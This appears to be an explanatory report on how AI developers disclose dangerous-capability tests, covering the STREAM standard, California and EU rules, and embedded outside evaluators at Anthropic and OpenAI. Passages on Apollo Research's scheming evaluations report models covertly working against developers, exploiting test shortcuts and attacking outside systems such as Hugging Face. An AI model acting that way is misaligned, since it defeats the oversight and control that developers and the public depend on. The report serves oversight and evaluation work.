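In October 2026, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, made the unusual claim that it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the launch post's frank account of how the company measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Moonshot put the model on sale first and promised the weights by 4 November, so nobody outside the company could check this when it was announced.

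The model's strong results on the British cyber ranges do not refute Moonshot's claim of a reduction, because a model can lose some skill and still be very capable, and attacking a network is a different task from writing an exploit. To measure the reduction, outsiders would need the version of the model from before it was made, which only Moonshot can supply.

They can, however, use the public weights to test whether the missing skill is easy to restore. Researchers have done something similar with Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist after developers filter the training data, and that common techniques can recover it. OpenAI's experience also suggests caution about relying on filtering. The company roughly halved several sets of biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet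 the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction.

Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a 598-billion-parameter model, on 1 December. In its launch post, Amazon (2026) emphasises coding, speed and cost, and marks which scores come from independent leaderboards. Those leaderboards cover ordinary work, and it is unclear what dangerous-capability tests Amazon or anyone else has run on Ergo. Reflection AI, by contrast, reported that two outside security firms had tested its Beam model.

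If outsiders find that a commercial model is more dangerous than its developer claimed, the developer can add filters, restrict accounts or withdraw the model. OpenAI acknowledges that it can do none of this for gpt-oss once people have downloaded it. Outsiders can check a safety claim most easily once a model's weights are public, but by then the developer cannot undo the release if the claim proves wrong.

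It can help if a company offers a model only as a service for a time before releasing its weights. In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, before Moonshot released its weights. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. If the result had been alarming, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. But such tests can't fully replace a worst-case experiment, because outsiders usually can't retrain a model without its weights.

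For K3.1 Pro, the warning came later. AISI published its results on 8 December, when anyone could already download the model.

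## Reporting rules: the STREAM standard and the laws of California and the EU

In 2025 OpenAI did not show METR the internal thresholds behind its biology rating for gpt-oss. By September 2026 OpenAI was publishing indicative thresholds for GPT-6 Astra's biology tests in a system card. Companies have often left out details such as threshold scores, the number of test runs and the experts' qualifications, even though these are of little use to an attacker. A voluntary standard called STREAM lists what a report on biology and chemistry tests should include. California and the EU require some disclosure, though much of what the EU requires goes only to a regulator.

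### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test relates to, which scores would be worrying or reassuring, and what a typical question looks like |
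| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there are, who wrote and checked the answers, who or what did the grading, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, tools, prompts and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did and who they were, or why there is no human comparison |
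| Interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, how long it had to study the results before release, and who disagreed |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, the criteria about human graders don't apply to a test graded by an AI model.

Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a full version, worth one point. To meet the minimum on elicitation, a developer has to list its methods, including how it prompted the model and which tools it provided. Full credit also requires details such as the token limit, the sampling settings and how the developer designed its prompts. For a human baseline, the minimum is the number of participants and their qualifications, and the full version adds how the developer recruited them. All of this has to be in the model report itself, so a developer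 gets no credit for experts' scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test.

STREAM also lets a developer leave out a dangerous detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. Readers have to trust the independent body, but they know that someone outside the company has seen the missing detail. The developer can also print a sample question with the pathogen and the method blacked out, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

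The standard rates only how a test is reported, so a company could earn every point with a careful account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that even a detailed report may not let outsiders reproduce the result, because the model version, the harness or the questions may be private.

STREAM lets evaluators choose how to measure statistical uncertainty, so a narrow margin like SecureBio's for GPT-5.5's virology score might well qualify. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), asks for the range of scores one would expect with a different set of similar questions. In its example, a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right has a range of 74% to 89%. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which matters because the same few groups work for companies and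 governments.

### A bare claim and a full one

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their criteria with sample passages about an invented model, Apex 2.7. If we treat the passages as describing a single test of laboratory skill, the bare claim would be that Apex scored 47.3% and human experts scored 62%. A full report would add the following:

| Group | Added information |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The concern is expert-level laboratory advice for novices with about $15,000. The developer had told an outside body in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks this skill. |
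| Test construction and grading | There were 48 questions with about six steps each. An AI model graded the answers, and three experts regraded a random 10%. The correlation between the two sets of grades was about 0.8. |
| Elicitation | The tested version was identical to the released one. The developer tried 47 techniques for getting past its refusals. |
| Model performance | The 95% interval was 42.1% to 52.5%, and the best run scored 68.8%. With better supporting software, the average rose to 52.6%. With that software, higher computing limits and the best of five answers, it rose to 63.7%. |
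| Baseline | The experts were 15 people with PhDs, 13 of them based in the United States. Their 95% interval was 51.7% to 72.3%. |
| Interpretation | The developer would say how it weighed these results and which ones would have led it to a different conclusion. |

The claim alone suggests that Apex is clearly worse than the experts and well below the 60% line. But with more effort, the model scores 63.7%, above both. The full report also gives a reason to doubt that higher figure. The developer scored five answers and kept the best, which an attacker without the answer key could not do. The average of 52.6% involved no such selection, so the most relevant figure is probably between the two.

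None of the added information would help anyone make a weapon. A developer that ran the test properly already has most of it, so reporting it would take little work.

### The o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* uses STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, who wrote the paper, are three of STREAM's eight authors. The scores reflect the companies' usual reporting, since all three reports came out before STREAM. Two people scored most tests separately, and the group then settled any differences. The companies could object before the scores became final.

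| Report | Criteria met at least in part | A useful detail | A notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions | It explained how OpenAI had changed ProtocolQA | No confidence intervals for the virology test |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | A threshold for each test | No sample question from a private 33-question test about biological weapons |
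| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Confidence intervals for the virology test | No scores from human experts |

At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria partly or fully, including eight fully. This is a rough minimum for what companies could safely publish, because one of them had already published that kind of detail about a dangerous-capability test. Some tests are more sensitive than others, but safety concerns can't explain why Google left out human scores that were already public.

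Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. But when Reed and colleagues added the missing human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison unfairly favors Gemini, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

The format of the virology test in OpenAI's o3 report hid an improvement. OpenAI had the models choose one answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio later required the models to select every correct answer to a question, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But a reader of the report could easily have concluded that o3 knew no more practical virology than o1.

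No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question or a full account of elicitation, and none stated concretely which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The first two gaps are partly excusable, because a sample question can be hazardous and elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. The third is less excusable, although Reed and colleagues accept that a company weighing many kinds of evidence may find it hard to commit to a rule in advance.

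Newer models have since replaced all three. It is unclear whether anyone has scored the 2026 reports in the same way. OpenAI's card for Astra is better on at least one point, since it includes thresholds and explains how OpenAI chose some of them. More detail also makes it easier to find mistakes such as the conflicting labels for the virology experts' score in OpenAI's cards.

### California's SB 53

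California's law is far less specific than STREAM. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. When such a company releases a new frontier model, section 22757.12(c) requires it to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The company can meet this requirement by including the summaries in a system card.

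Both the bare and the full claim about Apex would probably satisfy this rule. The law encourages companies to follow the industry's best practice in reporting but does not require it. Nor does it require outside evaluation, so a company could comply by truthfully stating that no outsider was involved. An earlier draft would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. That requirement, which is not in the final law, would have started only in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

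The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, covering a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, unless the information is available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A company might therefore argue that it does not have to report how much its model helps a human hacker, though the large developers already publish such results.

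#### Redactions

A company may redact what it publishes under the law when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the unredacted information for five years and, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, describe what kind of information it removed and why. These explanations could help readers tell whether the company removed information because it was hazardous or because it was a trade secret.

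But the duty to explain applies only to redactions, and the law requires only summaries. A company that writes a short summary has nothing to redact, so this rule doesn't require it to explain what it left out or keep the details for five years.

The law gives outsiders no routine right to see the unredacted version. The state's Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties, could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. It is unclear whether the Attorney General has brought a case or obtained any redacted material.

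The public learns even less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The late amendments also removed a duty to publish such assessments. This secrecy affects claims such as those by Anthropic and OpenAI that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography. If the companies assessed the risks of using those models, California officials may have summaries that outside researchers cannot get through a records request.

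### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

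The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to the most advanced models. It requires developers to give a detailed "Model Report" to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. Developers must publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

| Subject | California: public | EU: AI Office | EU: public |
|---|---|---|---|
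| Test results | Summary | All results relevant to the risk, with any human baselines | High-level description |
| Elicitation | No specific duty | Description of the methods | No specific duty |
| Samples of the model's answers | None | At least five random samples from each relevant test, and more on request | None |
| Outside evaluation | Extent of outsiders' involvement | Available reports from evaluators, and reasons for choosing them or for having none | No specific duty |
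| Redactions | Allowed on the grounds listed above | Only where national security law requires them | Allowed to protect safeguards, security and commercial secrets |

The AI Office therefore gets much of the information listed in STREAM. A developer must submit its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, although the Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer first sends its main justification for the release.

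The random samples are useful because the developer can't choose its most reassuring transcripts. But five samples are likely to catch only common problems. If a model exploited a shortcut in 10% of its runs, the chance that five samples would include at least one of those runs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for more, but it has to know which tests are worth examining further.

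#### When outside evaluation is required

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, both the developer's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test a model. One of the two exemptions covers a model that is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed or one that was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, so a model that sets records on them does not qualify.

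The other exemption applies if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. The search has to start early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it fails, the developer can still release the model, but must consider the lack of outside testing when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the exemption to the AI Office.

This makes the duty depend on the supply of evaluators. Biology is one of the areas where a developer's own judgement most needs checking, but also one where a search is most likely to fail, because specialists in dangerous pathogens are scarce. A duty without exemptions could have stopped releases merely because the few qualified groups were busy. The think tank interface had recommended a similar rule, with exemptions only after a four-week search. It argued that requiring outside assessment by default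 would give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market. If that happens, companies should need the exemption less often over time.

The Code requires outside evaluators to have expertise, good information security and no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A strict reading might exclude SecureBio, one of the most experienced biology evaluators, because it earns income from developers, while a loose one would admit firms that rely on the companies they judge. The AI Office was still seeking advice on who counts as qualified and independent in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop planned for July. Stricter rules would make evaluations more credible, but they could also leave more models without outside testing.

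The Code also covers the conditions of testing. Evaluators should get a helpful-only version of the model if one exists and is appropriate, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5 and no helpful-only version, which is clearly less time and access than the Code describes. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code, because the 20 days are an example and not a strict limit, and SecureBio was not GPT-5.5's only outside tester. Developers also may not store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without permission, which protects private questions.

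#### How the AI Office has used its powers

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate a model and require access to it under Article 92, order changes under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

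The Office soon began to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests on 1 September about safety, security and copyright. The two sources may describe separate rounds of requests or give different dates for the same round.

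The EU AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying the requests covered security, "external evaluation" and monitoring how people use models. The two companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office had found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

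The EU has therefore used its power to ask for withheld information. It is unclear whether the Office has also tested a model itself, or whether anything it received contradicted a company's public claims. The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model under Article 92(2), but it would draw on the same small group of specialists as the developers.

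Companies have longer to make older models comply. The deadline is 2 August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These include all three models whose reports Reed and colleagues compared.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. In October 2025, before the governor had signed it, MultiState (2025) suggested that it could align the two states' rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York officials have not yet been able to use it to examine what companies withhold.

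A federal law could replace some of these state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. According to Mills, the bill proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the penalty for a violation lasting more than four days could exceed California's maximum.

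## Evaluators inside the companies: contracts, publication rights and the pledges of September 2026

California requires large developers to report how far outsiders took part in assessing a model, but not whether those outsiders were free to publish what they found. Their freedom to publish depends mostly on the contracts they signed.

### What OpenAI's testers may publish

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators who test models before release. The evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. They may use their results in non-commercial research and publications, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the grounds on which it can refuse approval.

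The excerpts define confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's own work based on them, and the terms of the agreement. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends two years after OpenAI discloses a piece of information, except for trade secrets. The excerpts call the evaluator a "Supplier" in some places and a "Researcher" in another, so they probably come from more than one contract, and terms may vary.

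If an evaluator decides a week before a release that the model is more dangerous than the draft system card suggests, it can tell OpenAI, but it can't tell the public without OpenAI's approval. The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, but they contain no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator.

One excerpt exempts results on the publicly available version from confidentiality. But the definition of a non-public model includes unreleased versions and snapshots, so results from an early checkpoint appear to stay confidential even after the finished model is released. The same would apply to a helpful-only model, which is never released. The evaluator could repeat its tests on the public product, but the safeguards might hide the capability in dispute, as they did when GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request on SecureBio's DNA-screening test.

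Waiting two years for the findings would not help much either. Under these terms, what SecureBio learned about GPT-5.5 in April 2026 could stay confidential until April 2028. OpenAI had already released three newer models by November 2026.

In practice OpenAI has let evaluators publish some criticism. METR's account of the gpt-oss review listed recommendations that OpenAI had declined, although METR had to remove one passage. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has ever blocked a whole report, because an evaluator whose report was blocked might not be free to say so.

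### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published a standard, AEF-1, that gives evaluators more control. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, says it complies by choosing its own methods and controlling the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see each report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also discloses who paid for the work and says when it had too little access to judge some aspect of the model.

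SecureBio makes some of the redactions itself, to withhold biological details that could help an attacker. Whenever it removes something, it states whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Readers still can't check the hidden evidence, but they can tell whether a report's conclusions depend on it.

SecureBio goes beyond the standard by publishing its own report alongside the developer's, to keep its findings from being taken out of context. With GPT-5.5, only this separate report showed outsiders that OpenAI's system card described the safeguards more favourably than SecureBio did.

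SecureBio's rules could conflict with terms like those in OpenAI's excerpts. Those terms would make an unfavourable score from an unreleased checkpoint confidential, while SecureBio's rules bar the developer from suppressing it. SecureBio published scores from GPT-5.5's pre-release checkpoints, so OpenAI presumably approved their publication or had agreed to different terms.

Evaluators can also help readers by disclosing less favourable terms. METR (2026) said in its summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 that it had worked unpaid and written the first draft, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR had approved the final version. Readers can't tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic changed. METR had access to the model for 10 business days, half the period that the EU Code gives as suitable for most tests. It also said that it was not verifying compliance with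 any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### The promises of 12 September

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Apollo, tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss models that are never released, such as those that found the cryptographic weaknesses.

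On 12 September 2026, in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages of model cards and risk reports, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with an employee's access could look for what the company had omitted.

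Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day, saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's summary of that pledge specifies no level of access, so a company could probably keep the pledge with a much more limited programme than the one Altman described.

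#### The open letter

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter treats posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls to embed outside evaluators. It asks every leading AI company to do so, under at least these conditions:

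- The company doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they may report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
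- The company can't punish an evaluator for an unflattering report, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluator can count on funding even after publishing one.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, people from METR, SecureBio and other evaluators. Evaluators would gain work if every company embedded them, but the first condition could cost some of them income. SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers, and depending on what counts as "significant" business, it might have to choose between selling tests to a company and evaluating that company from the inside.

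### Claims that an evaluator can refute

On 22 September OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the principles define a "safety claim" as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately.

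OpenAI wants outsiders to assess its safety cases and to test whether its safeguards prevent models from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies would have time to fix problems before an evaluator published its findings, and could request redactions. A delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that a company overstated its evidence, because readers may rely on that evidence in the meantime.

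Apollo Research proposed a similar design a week later. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer states its safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them. Apollo concentrates on "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

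1. Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect reasoning that led to such an attempt.

These claims concern a model's behaviour, but the method would also suit claims about its capabilities. For example, a developer could claim that a model solves fewer than 10% of a given set of hacking tasks with the best available harness and 100 million tokens per attempt. An evaluator could refute this by getting a higher score under the same conditions, whereas "this model is not dangerous" is too vague to test. An evaluator with access to the company's records could also check whether staff had left out a stronger run, which METR could not do when it reviewed gpt-oss.

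A single example can refute a claim that something never happened, but confirming the claim is hard. If a model misbehaved in one of every 100,000 runs, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of including a case. The evaluator would need to sample about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance. A targeted search could do much better, but it would require access to all the records and a good idea of what to look for.

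### METR's findings at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

On 5 November, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, rather than on weapons or hacking. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this too, because AI that rapidly improves its successors could become hard to control. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase, rather than,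 say, extra computing power.

Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version that METR also read. That version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

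This is the clearest example so far of what an evaluator can learn from inside a company. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

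In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR, an outside evaluator, thus publicly questioned Anthropic's threshold claim roughly three months after the company made it.

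METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Withholding that information protects Anthropic's commercial lead, but a company that wants the industry to slow down could also call it a safety measure, and readers can't tell which consideration mattered more.

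METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was left out, which they don't learn from an ordinary system card.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research and METR had worked with OpenAI before. Transluce is a non-profit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.

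| Assessor | What it examines | What it has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and some staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training based on rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
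| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own tools for analysing model internals |

The pilot focuses on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards. None of the four projects appears designed to check a biological or cyber capability claim, such as OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Outsiders still rely on tests like SecureBio's and the AI Security Institute's for those claims.

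Embedded evaluators may also have much less access than employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

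Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings, so it would learn of an alarming discovery about such a model, but the public would not.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the project's publication terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

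A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a discarded version of a model did much better on a hacking test than the version in the system card. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI control over some of the most useful information an insider can offer.

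These terms are clearly better for readers than those in the 2025 excerpts, which made the agreement itself confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now describe their restrictions in public. But the new terms fall well short of the open letter's conditions on access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

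Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. He welcomes the pilot but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise, which is a fair reading of the published terms. Transluce and OpenAI plan to broaden access in early 2027, so the shortfall may be temporary.

By early December, METR's two reports on Anthropic were the main published results of the new access. Apollo and Transluce had not finished their work at OpenAI. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI had embedded anyone.

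### Whether access produces evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, is about how to make sure that this access leads to useful results. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and produce only a verdict. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is competent and independent.

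In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, goes further and argues that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature. Companies' claims about losing control of AI, Cotra says, are too vague to confirm or disprove, so evaluators should instead investigate open questions about risk and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other scientists would then have to trust the evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement.

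Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn from one another's methods, which they rarely share privately. Scientists who have no stake in faster development could join the debate about safety standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

Claims about dangerous capabilities are often more precise than the claims Cotra has in mind. An evaluator can now check a score on the virology test or a cyber range. But Cotra's criticism applies to many threshold claims, such as whether a model can attack "many" hardened systems. Apollo's design and Cotra's are also compatible, because an evaluator could test a company's claims and, in the same report, publish evidence on the questions the company left out.

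Information hazards are a harder problem for Cotra's proposal, especially in biology. For claims about biological weapons, the public may never get more than a summary and a qualified evaluator's word.

Even partial disclosure can be useful. After METR's November reports, Cotra concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatically faster progress, though she had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted version. Anthropic had said that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Readers could compare the two positions because METR had published some of its evidence along with its verdict.

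Even full access leaves some questions unsettled. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports widespread questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. An embedded evaluator can find out whether a company ran a test properly and reported all the results, but can't be sure whether a better harness would have shown the model to be more dangerous.

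### Money, access and the power to act

OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the result prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but a critical report could still lose an evaluator its next contract. Transluce has taken no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company concerned.

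Other arrangements raise more doubts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it could lose business if it reported that a popular model was unsafe. The money could greatly relieve the shortage of evaluators, but whether the arrangement meets the open letter's first condition depends on what other business the two companies do together. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

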